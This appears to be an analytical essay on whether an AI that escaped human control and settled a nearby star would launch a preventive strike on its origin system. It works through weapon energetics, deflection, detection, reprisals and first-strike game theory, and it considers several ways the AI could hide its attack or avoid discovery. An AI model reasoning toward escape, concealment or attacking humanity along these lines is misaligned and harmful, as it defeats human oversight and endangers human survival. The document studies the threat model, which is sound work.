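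The origin system would also have factories, power stations and perhaps a swarm of collectors around the Sun. Their value to the AI is roughly the time it would save by not building its own. If the AI's ships fly at half light speed, it could reach an empty star five light-years away in 10 years and complete a swarm there in another 31, for a total of 41 years. Reaching an origin system ten light-years away would take 20 years, so capturing a complete swarm there would save about 21 years on one star, if the war took no time and damaged nothing.

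Existing industry would be worth more to an AI that was bad at building its own. The 1980 probe design needed 500 years to make a copy of itself, so a working industrial base could save an AI with such probes centuries. An AI that still depended on imported microchips, like the probe that Borgue and Hein designed, might value a chip factory more than a thousand star systems with no industry. But if it destroyed the factories in the attack, it would lose the only thing there that it couldn't get elsewhere.

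Sandberg assumes that nobody can gain by seizing resources that someone else has claimed, because a defender able to convert matter into energy could use up or scatter everything before the invader got it. The invader would then have used up its own resources for nothing. Sandberg makes an exception for invaders that want something other than resources, and an AI trying to prevent a rival expansion would be one of them. Defenders who wrecked their own solar system would be helping such an AI achieve its aim, so threatening to do this could deter a raid but not a preventive strike.

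### What delay costs

An AI that stops to fight may lose access to distant galaxies. Ord estimates that the volume within reach shrinks by about one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies, each year. The AI would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies by delaying a million years, and about 2% by delaying 100 million years. These proportions are nearly the same for any travel speed between 2% and 100% of light speed.

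*The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia article, places the limit at the same distance as Ord. The estimate assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the expansion's acceleration, stays constant, but recent observations have raised doubts about this. *ΛCDM* (2025), a paper on the standard model of cosmology, reports evidence at three to four standard deviations that dark energy is changing, based on a survey of over 20 million galaxies combined with other data. In an extreme version of the fit, the expansion is no longer accelerating today. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, find compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying, and one model they tested favours a future in which the universe may collapse.

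The evidence that dark energy is changing isn't settled. *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy* (Macpherson and Valogiannis, 2026) reports a simulation of 20 observers in a lumpy universe that constant dark energy describes well on average. One of the 20 would have inferred a change like the reported one. A researcher quoted by the Niels Bohr Institute (2026) called the latest results from another survey "still not definitive". If the acceleration stops for good, there may be no limit on how many galaxies can be reached, and waiting would no longer put any of them out of range. If the universe collapses, everyone has limited time, and each year spent on war leaves them less time to use whatever they have settled.

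Even with constant dark energy, a strike can delay the AI's expansion by far less time than the strike itself takes. Suppose the AI controls one star and spends a tenth of its power on weapons for ten years. If it uses the other nine-tenths to launch its intergalactic probes during that time, the launch takes 40 minutes longer than the six hours it would take at full power. If it launches the probes before it starts on the weapons, the strike doesn't delay them at all. The AI would lose the full time only if it put off its whole expansion until the war was over, and it would lose about 300 galaxies if the war lasted a century.

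That would be a small loss if it prevented a serious rival. If a rival had a 1% chance of taking half the reachable galaxies, the expected loss would be 100 million galaxies. But gaining the Sun would not by itself justify a delay for an AI that valued all stars equally. Ord's figure of three galaxies a year amounts to thousands of stars every second, so delaying its expansion by one second would lose the AI more than it could gain by capturing the origin system.

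## Calculations of what an attack would cost and whether it would work

The escaped AI could gain a great deal by stopping a rival, but only if its attack worked. In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an essay on war between galaxies, in which he concluded that a prepared defender would have the advantage. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, retold it in a 2026 video. The two sides in this scenario are much smaller and closer together than Millidge's galaxies, but the weapons are the same, so we can estimate how each weapon would perform over ten light-years.

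### War between two galaxies

Millidge imagines two civilisations that each control every star in their own galaxy and have every technology that known physics allows. They are 2.5 million light-years apart, about the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda. The attacker can fire lasers, send invasion ships, or launch *relativistic kill vehicles*, objects that travel at a large fraction of light speed and destroy their target by hitting it.

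A laser gives no warning, because nothing can arrive before its light does. But the attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. A laser can therefore hit planets and stars, which move predictably, but not a habitat that keeps changing course. A kill vehicle can steer as it gets closer, but it is slower than light, so a defender who saw the launch would have up to 250,000 years to prepare and would only have to nudge the vehicle off course. Invasion ships have to brake, which means pointing a bright exhaust at the defender for thousands of years.

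A sensible defender would therefore spread its people over billions of moving habitats, surround its galaxy with sensors and hide weapons for a second strike. The attacker would then use more resources in the war than it could gain, so even an AI that wanted only paperclips would do better to stay in its own galaxy. Millidge allows two exceptions. A surprise attack could cripple a young or careless civilisation that kept its industry around fixed stars, and an attacker that hated its target might be willing to fight even if it lost more than it gained.

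*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics review from 2026, raises nine objections to Millidge's essay but calls its conclusion probably right. One objection is that laser beams spread out, so hitting a small target in another galaxy would take a far wider mirror than Millidge assumes. The review gives a width of at least 100 billion kilometres, which is too high. Focusing green light on a circle 600 kilometres across in Andromeda would take a mirror about 50 million kilometres wide, a third of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That is still thousands of times wider than the mirror Millidge had in mind.

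A more important objection is that Millidge assumes two equal sides, which makes a stalemate much more likely. An escaped AI and the system it left would probably be very unequal, and neither would have a galaxy to hide in. Millidge also expects the defender's advantage to shrink at shorter distances, leaving only a small advantage in a war between neighbouring solar systems.

### What a launch costs

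An object of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of

(*γ* − 1)*mc*², where *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

and *c* is the speed of light. *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016) uses this formula to show that a one-kilogram spacecraft at 30% of light speed carries about as much energy as a one-megaton nuclear bomb. At 90% of light speed, *γ* is 2.29, and one tonne carries about 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules, or 28,000 megatons. All of humanity currently uses that much energy in about ten weeks. The Sun gives it off in a third of a microsecond.

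One tonne would devastate a region of the Earth but probably wouldn't end civilisation. Estimates often put the energy of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs at around 100 million megatons, and matching it would take about 3,600 tonnes at the same speed. The table shows how long an attacker would need to collect the energy for each mass if none were wasted.

| Attacker's power supply | One tonne at 90% of light speed | 3,600 tonnes |
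| --- | --- | --- |
| One square kilometre of solar panels, as far from its star as the Earth is from the Sun | 2,700 years | 10 million years |
| One terawatt, or about a thousand large power stations | 4 years | 13,000 years |
| Humanity's current energy use | 10 weeks | 700 years |
| 1% of the Sun's output | 30 microseconds | a tenth of a second |

A real launcher would waste much of its energy. *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018) estimates that a rocket of several tonnes would need terawatts or tens of terawatts of propulsion power to get close to light speed. That is about what all of Earth's industry uses today, and far more than a probe that has just landed on an asteroid could supply.

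An attack therefore takes a large share of a young colony's energy, but very little of the energy available to a colony that uses a sizeable part of its star's output. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that an AI could go from one square kilometre of panels to a full swarm of collectors in 31 years. At that rate, it would only have to wait a few decades before energy no longer limited an attack. If its machines took 500 years to copy themselves, like the 1980 probe design, weapons would compete with settlement for energy for centuries.

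### Beams at ten light-years

Laser beam spreading matters much less between neighbouring stars. From ten light-years away, a mirror nine kilometres wide could focus green light on a spot the size of the Earth. If the beam carried 1% of the Sun's output, it would be about 20 million times as strong as normal sunlight and would deliver enough energy to boil the oceans in a quarter of an hour. A colony with only as much power as humanity has now would add about 0.01% to the Earth's sunlight, which would hurt nobody.

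Aiming is also easier than in Millidge's war, where the delay is 250,000 times as long and a tiny change of course is enough to avoid being hit. The attacker's information would be 20 years out of date when the beam arrived, but astronomers can predict the Earth's position much further ahead than that. Habitats that changed course would still be in danger. If a habitat changed its speed by one metre per second just after the attacker saw it, it could be about 600,000 kilometres from its expected position 20 years later. An attacker with 1% of the Sun's output could widen the beam to cover everywhere the habitat might be and still make it 2,000 times as bright as sunlight. The habitat would have to change its speed by about 50 metres per second to force the attacker to spread the beam until it was no stronger than sunlight.

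The defender might see the power supply being built, with a ten-year delay, because the swarm of collectors would dim its star and glow in the infrared. But from a distance, collectors that power a laser look much the same as collectors that power computers. A civilisation that wanted to be safe from beams therefore couldn't rely on a warning and would have to move a large part of its people and industry off the Earth in advance.

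### Projectiles and how to deflect them

A kill vehicle launched from ten light-years away at 90% of light speed takes 11.1 years to arrive. The light from its launch takes ten years, so a defender who notices the launch has 13 months' warning. At 10% of light speed, the warning would be 90 years.

A defender who misses the launch has very little time to act. Suppose a telescope on Earth first sees the vehicle at a distance of one light-hour, between the distances of Jupiter and Saturn. That light took an hour to reach Earth, and the vehicle is now less than seven minutes behind it. The review of Millidge's essay puts the time to act at this range at about 4,000 seconds, but that is the vehicle's whole flight time from there to Earth. Only a laser stationed further out could use most of that time.

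A year before impact, a sideways speed of 20 centimetres per second would be enough to make the vehicle miss the Earth, but seven minutes before impact, it would need at least 16 kilometres per second. Blowing the vehicle up at that point might not help much, since the fragments would keep nearly all of its energy and most would still be heading for the Earth.

The review also says that deflection takes more energy than Millidge suggests, about 10²⁰ joules to give a million-tonne vehicle a push of 25 metres per second. Accelerating the same vehicle to 90% of light speed takes about 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much, so the defender still needs far less energy than the attacker, provided it has already built the lasers and sees the vehicle coming.

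There are several ways to detect a fast-moving weapon before it arrives. *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects* (2020) studies whether telescopes could pick up the heat of a fast object as gas, sunlight and the solar wind warm it on its way through the solar system. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (2015) suggests that an object moving extremely close to light speed would scatter the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and that this might be visible from a great distance. The attacker could make its weapons harder to detect by keeping them small, cold and a little slower.

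Dust could help defenders detect an attacking spacecraft and protect against it. Collisions with dust probably do most of the damage to a small craft travelling at around a tenth of light speed, according to *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016). Defenders could scatter more dust along the likely approach, where collisions would light up the craft and might blind it. Blinding it would help because an unguided shot from ten light-years away would have to be accurate to about one part in 15 billion to hit the Earth.

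An attacker with most of a star's output could respond to all of this by launching many vehicles. It could launch 10,000 one-tonne vehicles with the energy the Sun gives off in three milliseconds, and the defender would have to find and deflect nearly all of them. A defender with its own swarm could probably do that. Humanity today has no lasers that could deflect these vehicles and would have trouble stopping even one.

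### Invasion ships and hostile replicators

Braking would reveal an invasion ship over short distances too. A 1,000-tonne ship slowing from 90% of light speed over ten years would have to shed an average of about 370 terawatts, roughly 20 times the power humanity uses. According to the review of Millidge's essay, a ship could brake without fuel with a magnetic sail, which drags against the thin gas between the stars, but the sail would also glow.

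Where the ship could land matters more. In a fully settled galaxy, every useful rock has an owner nearby. In the solar system today, almost everything beyond the Earth is empty, and a self-replicating probe that got there unnoticed could build an army before attacking. It would also have recent news, and could wait to attack until people began preparing to expand. But it would be harder for the probe to grow in the best hiding places. At Pluto's distance, sunlight is over 1,500 times weaker than on Earth, so the probe would need fusion power or would have to move closer to the Sun, where people are more likely to find it.

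Stone's argument that attackers will eventually win by redesigning their weapons depends heavily on self-replicating machines. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone gave a 75% chance that such machines could destroy even a civilisation spread across a galaxy. One respondent argued that people could defend against hostile probes, and that a civilisation with a single working Dyson swarm would be almost impossible to wipe out unless our physics is badly wrong.

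Stone has since come to expect that defence will win, and thinks hostile probes may be easy to stop unless someone releases them into uninhabited space and they have time to grow. An escaped AI fits this exception well, because it starts among uninhabited stars and may have decades to build before anyone pursues it.

### Whether the strike would arrive in time

A projectile launched from ten light-years away at 90% of light speed hits 21 years after the most recent events the attacker could see at launch. But the AI must first reach its new star and build a weapon. The table counts years from the AI's departure and assumes it spends 31 years building before it launches, a figure taken from Armstrong and Sandberg.

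| Distance and outward speed | AI arrives | Weapons leave | Impact | Date of its latest news from home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.25 light-years at 50% of light speed | year 9 | year 40 | year 44 | year 35 |
| 10 light-years at 20% | year 50 | year 81 | year 92 | year 71 |
| 10 light-years at 50% | year 20 | year 51 | year 62 | year 41 |
| 10 light-years at 80% | year 13 | year 44 | year 55 | year 34 |

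The outward speed of 20% of the speed of light is the target of Breakthrough Starshot, a research programme on tiny laser-driven spacecraft. Starshot's craft could not stop at their destination, so an AI would need more capable craft even for the slowest trip considered here.

A capable rival would have launched probes before any of these impacts. The people at home don't have to travel before they start building, and they begin with much more than a square kilometre of solar panels. If they had an AI as good as the escaped one and let it build freely, it could finish a swarm by about year 31 and send out its first probes well before that. Even if it waited until year 31 to launch them at half light speed, they would be more than 15 light-years away when the strike landed in year 62, and the swarm would have been running for 31 years.

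The strike is much more likely to work against a slow rival. If the people at home banned advanced AI after the escape and took a century to launch anything, an impact in year 62 would come 38 years before the launch. But the AI can't wait to find out whether its rival is slow. When its weapons leave in year 51, its latest news is from year 41, and a solar system that looked quiet in year 41 could be full of probes by year 62.

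If the colony stopped growing once it had as much power as humanity has now, it would need centuries to collect the energy for an attack on the scale of the dinosaur-killing asteroid. If it used that power to build more collectors instead, it would be ready to attack within a few years. A colony that builds quickly therefore has little reason to attack before its swarm of collectors is nearly finished, and by then a rival of equal ability would have finished one too.

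The delay would be much shorter if the AI had left weapons in the outer solar system on its way out. But it would have had to build them in secret, close to the people it was running from. If those people found the weapons, they would know the AI was hostile and could study its technology.

### Survivors and reprisals

To prevent a rival expansion, the AI has to destroy every group that could launch one. If it has a 99% chance of destroying each base, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of the number of bases, or about 90% for ten bases and 37% for a hundred. Even if every weapon hits, the attack could fail because of a single base that the AI doesn't know about.

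Humans are now about as easy a target as they will ever be. Wiblin describes them as a single-planet species on an orbit predictable for billions of years, and thinks they could almost certainly have backups on random orbits around the solar system within 1,000 years. Each new base makes a complete strike harder. People also have reason to disperse even if they don't expect an attack, because the same bases would protect them against asteroids and other disasters.

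News of an impact would take ten years to reach the AI, and new weapons would take another 11 to arrive, so survivors would have about 21 years before any second strike that took account of the first one's results. The AI could keep firing without waiting for that news, but it would have to aim using what it had seen before the war began.

Survivors could retaliate sooner. If they launched a vehicle at 90% of light speed on the day of the impact, it would reach the AI 13 months after the news that its attack had failed. If the AI had made the half-light-speed journey in the table, the vehicle would arrive in year 73. Probes that left the new colony at half light speed in year 51 could have reached about 20 other systems by then, but none of them would have had the 31 years needed to build a swarm. The AI would probably survive, but it could lose the only system it had developed.

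The damage survivors could do in return depends on their energy supply. A group with one terawatt could launch one tonne about every four years, which would hardly damage a swarm around a star. A civilisation that had its own swarm before the attack could have hidden weapons far from Earth, ready to fire if the planet went silent. The risk of reprisal is therefore low when the origin system is weak. But a weak system is also less likely to launch a dangerous expansion soon, so the AI would gain less by destroying it.

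### The dispute over whether interstellar war is practicable

In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Torres argued that settling space could lead to catastrophic wars. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) sets out the argument, which starts from Thomas Hobbes's view that people without a common government become violent out of competition, fear and the desire for reputation. Torres thinks no government could hold distant colonies together, because messages would take too long and the colonists would evolve into different species. Torres also thinks the colonies' weapons would be so powerful that threats of retaliation might not keep the peace. In Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), Torres wrote that humanity could be more likely to be wiped out in a colonised universe.

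Philosophical Disquisitions gives a less pessimistic reading, in which the argument shows only that people couldn't rule out such a war, and distance would probably make one less likely. Colonies that share no resources and rarely talk have little to fight over, and people may not care what their neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. An escaped AI has a stronger reason to care, because its neighbours may be able to build a rival for the same stars.

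In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, the astronomer Milan Ćirković goes further and suggests that "interstellar warfare" may be an oxymoron. Defenders would have better information, shorter supply lines and all their forces in one place, and Ćirković thinks this would give them an advantage of several orders of magnitude. They could also destroy whatever the invader had come for, while the invader could instead take any of billions of undefended stars. A weapon meant to destroy the Milky Way would need as much energy as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release, just to pull the galaxy's stars apart, and the process would last at least tens of millions of years.

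Ćirković also expects minds that did not evolve biologically to leave aggression and territorial instincts behind. But an escaped AI could attack without any instinct for aggression if it calculated that attacking would protect its goal. If its aim was to stop a rival from launching, taking undefended stars instead would not achieve that.

Ćirković makes an exception for a huge technological imbalance, which is possible between humans and aliens but very unlikely between two groups of humans. An escaped AI could have that kind of lead over humans who had no capable AI of their own. Ćirković's case for the defender would be much stronger if the escaped AI faced an equally capable AI. Even a lead over humans might not last, because they could build a more capable AI during the decades the escaped AI spent travelling and preparing its attack.

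## Strategic models of striking first across interstellar distance

Even an attack that is likely to work can be a mistake, because survivors or onlookers may hit back. Waiting is also dangerous if the other side might strike first. Models of this choice nearly always describe two alien civilisations that have just discovered each other, so their conclusions need adjusting before they fit an AI and the system it left.

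### The Dark Forest argument

The best-known case for striking first comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), which compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters, where anyone who finds another hunter should shoot at once. Its axioms are that survival is every civilisation's first need, and that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. Two further claims turn these axioms into a reason to kill strangers. The first, which Liu calls the chain of suspicion, is that no civilisation can know whether another is peaceful, or whether the other believes it to be peaceful, and so on. The second is that a backward civilisation may overtake an advanced one in less time than a message takes to travel between them.

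Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* reaches much the same conclusion from the instrumental goals that Bostrom attributes to intelligent agents, so the argument would apply to AIs as well as aliens. A society that expects to live for a very long time might treat a threat a million years away much as people treat one a century away. Even a weak neighbour could be deadly, because it could broadcast the society's location to a stronger one.

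Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, objects that space is mostly transparent, so anyone with a good enough telescope could see a civilisation's large structures even if it sent no messages. Powerful hostile civilisations should therefore have found us already. If they are all hiding by building nothing large, it isn't clear which of them would have the means to destroy others.

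The two axioms also don't lead to war by themselves. Ou (2026) proves this in *Dark Forest Theory*, using software that checks each step of the proof. Peace can last if the two sides can verify each other's intentions, if someone can enforce agreements, if attacks usually fail, or if the two sides can deal with each other quickly and often. Ou also finds that the argument supports hiding much better than attacking. A civilisation that values survival above all should hide if any other civilisation is hostile and broadcasting makes it easier to find, while attacking makes sense only under narrower conditions.

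### When fear makes attack the safer choice

In a *Hobbesian trap*, two sides attack each other only because each fears that the other will. The usual example is a homeowner with a gun who surprises an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot first in case the other does.

In Ou's model, a strike destroys its target with probability *q*. A failed strike reveals the attacker, and the target strikes back with the same probability of success. The table shows the probability that the side making the choice is destroyed.

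| Choice | Weapons work 80% of the time: other side waits | Other side strikes | Weapons work 30% of the time: other side waits | Other side strikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 0% | 80% | 0% | 30% |
| Strike first | 16% | 16% | 21% | 21% |

If *r* is the chance that the other side will strike and *q* is the chance that a strike works, waiting carries a risk of *r* × *q* and striking a risk of (1 − *q*) × *q*. Ignoring the cost of the weapons, striking is safer when *r* is greater than 1 − *q*. That means the chance of being attacked must exceed 20% if weapons work 80% of the time, or 70% if they work 30% of the time.

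Peace and war can both be stable here, since each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call a choice *risk-dominant* if it is better for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or wait. If 10% of civilisations attack no matter what, attacking is risk-dominant once weapons work more than 45% of the time.

Ou shows that whether suspicion grows until war is certain depends entirely on how fear is assumed to affect the decision to attack. If each side assumes that a peaceful opponent's chance of attacking equals its fear of being attacked, a 10% fear becomes 19%, then 27%, and eventually 100%. If every peaceful civilisation would attack only when its fear passed 20%, a 10% threat would leave all of them below that point and the fear would stop growing.

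The table also assumes that a first strike can stop an attack the other side was going to make. A homeowner can do that, but an AI at another star can stop only the attacks that the origin system would launch after the AI's weapon lands. Only those attacks count as a reason to strike, so the trap is weaker between stars than it is for the homeowner.

### Surprise attacks and hidden fleets

*Colder Wars*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that first strikes in space are almost guaranteed. Nuclear weapons made a first strike tempting early in the Cold War because a country could attack from many places at once, each blow was devastating, nothing could stop the missiles, and the victim had no time to react. Gwern thinks all four conditions apply even more strongly in space. An attacker can approach from any direction and throw asteroids or comets, perhaps with lasers dug into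 them to fight off the defenders. Because the asteroid would only have to last until it hit, the defenders would have to win that fight outright before then.

Gwern's description is about right for a planet with no lasers in space. But a prepared defender would have some warning and could deflect a fast projectile with far fewer resources than the attacker would need to launch it.

During the Cold War, missile submarines made a first strike much less attractive because they would survive it and could retaliate. Gwern considers the same solution in space. Each star system could keep a fleet hidden in deep space, listening for a regular signal from home, and if the signal stopped, the fleet would set off to take revenge. Such a fleet deters only an attacker who believes it exists, so its owner has to advertise it without revealing its location. The fleet could also start a war by mistake if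 the transmitter broke.

Gwern doubts deterrence mainly because the victim may not know whom to punish. The material in a nuclear bomb helps investigators identify the country that made it. An asteroid from the victim's own solar system carries no such evidence, and an attacker could even throw one system's asteroids at another to start a war between them. An escaped AI would benefit less from this anonymity than an unknown alien would, because if something destroyed the Earth a few decades after the escape, the AI would be the obvious suspect, although the survivors might not know where to find it.

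### Punishment by survivors and witnesses

*MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War. (MAD is mutually assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be ruined.) In 1954, a study group working for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed starting a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten America. Its logic resembles the Dark Forest argument, but the United States never acted on it, partly because some Soviet warheads would have got through and losing even one city would have been a disaster.

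Korhonen argues that an interstellar attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies every important target, hits them all hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and has no witnesses able and willing to attack it. If it is 95% sure of each of these four conditions, its chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. At 90%, the chance is about 34%.

Korhonen judges whether this is enough to deter an attacker by borrowing an assumption from writing on nuclear strategy, that the prospect of losing ten cities would deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8% of the population, so an 18.5% chance of losing everything should be more than enough. But the 95% and 90% are invented, and the formula counts every failure as leading to punishment, even though a single small habitat that survived might never retaliate.

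An escaped AI that attacked the system it left might also hear from the survivors much later. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 survivors, growing at 1% a year, could reach seven billion people in a little over 700 years. Growth at that rate would actually take about 1,400 years, since 700 would require 2%, but either period is short for an AI that plans to last millions of years.

Witnesses matter because anyone who sees an unprovoked attack has a reason to fear the attacker. Korhonen thinks the witnesses would most likely be relatives of the attacker or the victim, such as colonies of the same species, because independent civilisations are probably rare. A powerful civilisation might imitate a weak one as bait to find out which neighbours are dangerous.

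In Ou's model, this kind of punishment makes waiting safer than attacking, whatever the target intends, if outsiders destroy attackers with a probability of at least *q*², where *q* is the probability that a weapon works. The threshold is 64% for weapons that work 80% of the time, but only 9% for those that work 30%. Outsiders can therefore easily deter an attacker with poor weapons, but would struggle to deter a frightened one with good weapons.

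Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue in *A Game of Stars* that neither side could understand the other after first contact. People learn an unknown language by watching how its speakers use it, which they can't do by exchanging signals over many years. Without communication, fear pushes both sides towards the risk-dominant choice, which is to attack. Jebari has also argued for peace after first contact, with different co-authors.

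Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, consider civilisations beyond the two that might fight. A civilisation close to us would be evidence of many more that we hadn't noticed. If something keeps all of these from attacking us, the new neighbour probably won't attack either, and two sides that both believe this can avoid the trap of striking first out of fear of each other. Jebari and Asker don't specify what prevents the attacks, so their argument doesn't show whether an attacker would be punished.

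### What an unseen third party does to the argument

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, compared 16 treatments of whether to strike first. Ten of them, including the two-player game behind *A Game of Stars*, assume that everyone who might act is already known, but nobody in space can be sure of that. Dam uses a model to examine how far an argument for attacking, or for anything else, still holds when someone unseen might be watching.

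In one model, a civilisation or AI called V has found another, U. V can strike U, collaborate with it, or do neither, and keeps to that choice for a first time step and *n* later ones. V wants to survive for as many steps as possible. Parties V hasn't seen may attack V, strike U, or help V survive, either in response to V's choice or regardless of it. Nothing V has observed rules any of this out.

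V first works out which of two courses is better if no unseen party acts. Let *m* be the number of extra steps it expects from the better course, and let *a* be its chance of getting through a step in which nobody attacks it. Dam proves that this course remains better under every possible belief about the unseen parties exactly when V puts the chance that any of them acts at no more than

*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

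If V thinks the chance is higher, the other course is better under some belief about what they would do. The result applies when there are two or more later steps, U is close enough to reply within one step, and V has not observed that the courses being compared would destroy it.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which an unseen party attacks V immediately if V takes the course that looked better, but protects V almost perfectly if V takes the other. V could then lose up to *a*(*n* − 1) steps by taking the first course. If the chance that someone acts is *w*, V gains *m* with probability 1 − *w* and loses almost *a*(*n* − 1) with probability *w*. At the threshold, the expected gain equals the expected loss.

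In Dam's main example, V has the strongest possible reason to strike, because it knows that U will attack it in every later step. Each attack by U destroys V 99% of the time, each strike by V destroys U 90% of the time, and *a* is 0.9. Nobody attacks V in the first step, so V has a 90% chance of reaching the first later step either way. If V has struck, U survives only 10% of the time, and V's chance of reaching the second later step is 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.99), or about 0.73. If V has done neither, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.008. Adding V's chances of being there at the start of each step gives 2.63 steps for striking and 1.91 for doing neither, so *m* is 0.722 and the threshold is 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445.

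| Later steps (*n*) | Expected steps if V strikes | Expected steps if V does neither | *m* | *a*(*n* − 1) | Highest tolerable chance that an unseen party acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.63 | 1.91 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 |
| 6 | 4.89 | 1.91 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 |
| 200 | 9.20 | 1.91 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 |

The threshold falls because the benefit of striking levels off. V has a 10% chance of dying from some other cause in each step, so it can't expect to last much beyond ten steps even with U gone. A powerful enough helper could keep it alive for nearly all two hundred steps. If V can rule out help, the three thresholds become 0.471, 0.473 and 0.474, so the fall to 0.039 depends entirely on the possibility of a very capable helper.

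Distance raises the threshold because a distant party's reply takes longer to arrive. Over six later steps, the threshold is 0.525 if no reply can arrive before the third step and 0.768 if none can arrive before the fifth. But V can't be certain that no one is closer.

An unseen party can also make striking safer for reasons other than deterrence. In another of Dam's examples, a strong attacker has already found V and has one attack to use. If V does nothing, the strong attacker attacks it. If V strikes U, it reveals itself to a weak attacker, which attacks first and has a 10% chance of destroying it. Because V may already be gone, it is then a slightly worse target, and the strong attacker chooses another. V can expect to last 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

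These results don't prove that striking first is wrong. Dam writes that they "recommend no course", and the threshold is below one half for every course, so an argument for leaving U alone has the same weakness. Dam doesn't estimate how likely unseen parties are. An AI with a definite view of who else is out there and how they would react could calculate its chances directly and might still strike well above the threshold. The model also assumes that strikes use no resources, that each attack destroys everything or nothing, and that V's only goal is survival.

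### Attacking a system the AI already knows

An escaped AI would know where the origin system is, what has happened there, and what its people probably want. It could also talk to them in their own languages, so Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's translation problem doesn't arise, though either side could still disbelieve the other. Jebari and Asker's reassurance doesn't apply either, because finding an alien neighbour by chance would suggest that the galaxy is crowded, but the AI has this neighbour because it came from there.

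Knowing people's intentions may not reassure the AI, since they would probably want to stop it. That knowledge also goes out of date, especially if another AI takes over at home. Ou combines the chance that a neighbour is hostile now with the chance that it becomes a threat before anyone can check. If these are 10% and 30%, the combined chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%, well above the 20% needed to justify striking with weapons that work 80% of the time. The AI's knowledge of history helps it estimate the first chance much more than the second. But this calculation treats every neighbour that becomes able to attack as one that will, and a neighbour would also have to find the escaped AI.

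This last condition makes the biggest difference. If the origin doesn't know where the AI is, the fear is no longer mutual, and a strike could give the AI away because a projectile's path points roughly back to where it came from. Ou's model can take this into account. If striking makes the origin *k* times as likely to find the AI, and *r* is now the chance that the origin would attack if it did, striking is safer only when *r* is greater than *k*(1 − *q*). With weapons that work 80% of the time, doubling the chance of discovery raises the threshold from 20% to 40%. Multiplying it by five raises the threshold to 100%, so striking is never safer. The AI could reduce this risk by firing from a star system it didn't otherwise use.

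An escaped AI probably couldn't hide for long while it was expanding. Smith's objection implies that a swarm of collectors around a star would be visible from the origin once the light arrived. If survival comes before everything else, the Dark Forest argument makes a stronger case for hiding than for striking, but an AI that wants to use many stars would have to give up much of what it escaped for in order to hide. It can most safely leave the origin alone while it is small and hidden, which is also when it has the least to attack with.

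Witnesses remain a problem even though the AI knows its target. In Korhonen's formula, an attacker that is 95% sure of each of the four conditions has an 18.5% chance of being punished, and being completely certain of the targets only lowers that to 14%. The AI's records would show where the origin's bases were when it left, but not where people had settled since. A colony it hadn't noticed could survive the attack and witness it. The AI's own distant copies might also be watching, and any whose goals had drifted from its own would learn that it attacks potential rivals.

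Dam's threshold still applies, but the known aggressor poorly represents an origin system that can't find the AI. If U's attacks destroyed V only 5% of the time instead of 99%, *m* over two later steps would drop from 0.722 to 0.036 and the threshold from 0.445 to about 0.04. If U never attacked, V would gain nothing by striking. The case for a first strike is strongest when the origin is already searching for the AI and is likely to find it, provided the AI's weapon can hit before the origin launches its own.

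The calculations by Ou, Korhonen and Dam are all about survival. An AI whose survival was secure might still attack to stop a rival from taking stars it wanted, and none of the three calculates what that territory would be worth.

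## Bargaining models and scenarios in which a deal replaces an attack

An escaped AI and a rival that wants the same stars could agree to divide them instead of fighting. War uses up weapons, ships and perhaps whole settlements, so both sides would do better to agree in advance to the division the war would have produced. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) treats this waste as the central puzzle about war. To explain a war between rational opponents, one has to show why they failed to find a deal both preferred, not only that the gains from attacking exceeded the losses.

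### Why a deal should exist

Fearon imagines two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the damage a war would do to the AI and the origin system, as shares of the prize. Both prefer peace if the AI gets a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Suppose the prize is 1,000 stars, the AI has a 70% chance of winning, and a war would do each side damage equivalent to losing 100 stars. The AI should accept anything above 600 stars, and the origin system should be willing to give up anything below 800. Being stronger gets the AI more stars, but doesn't by itself give it a reason to fight.

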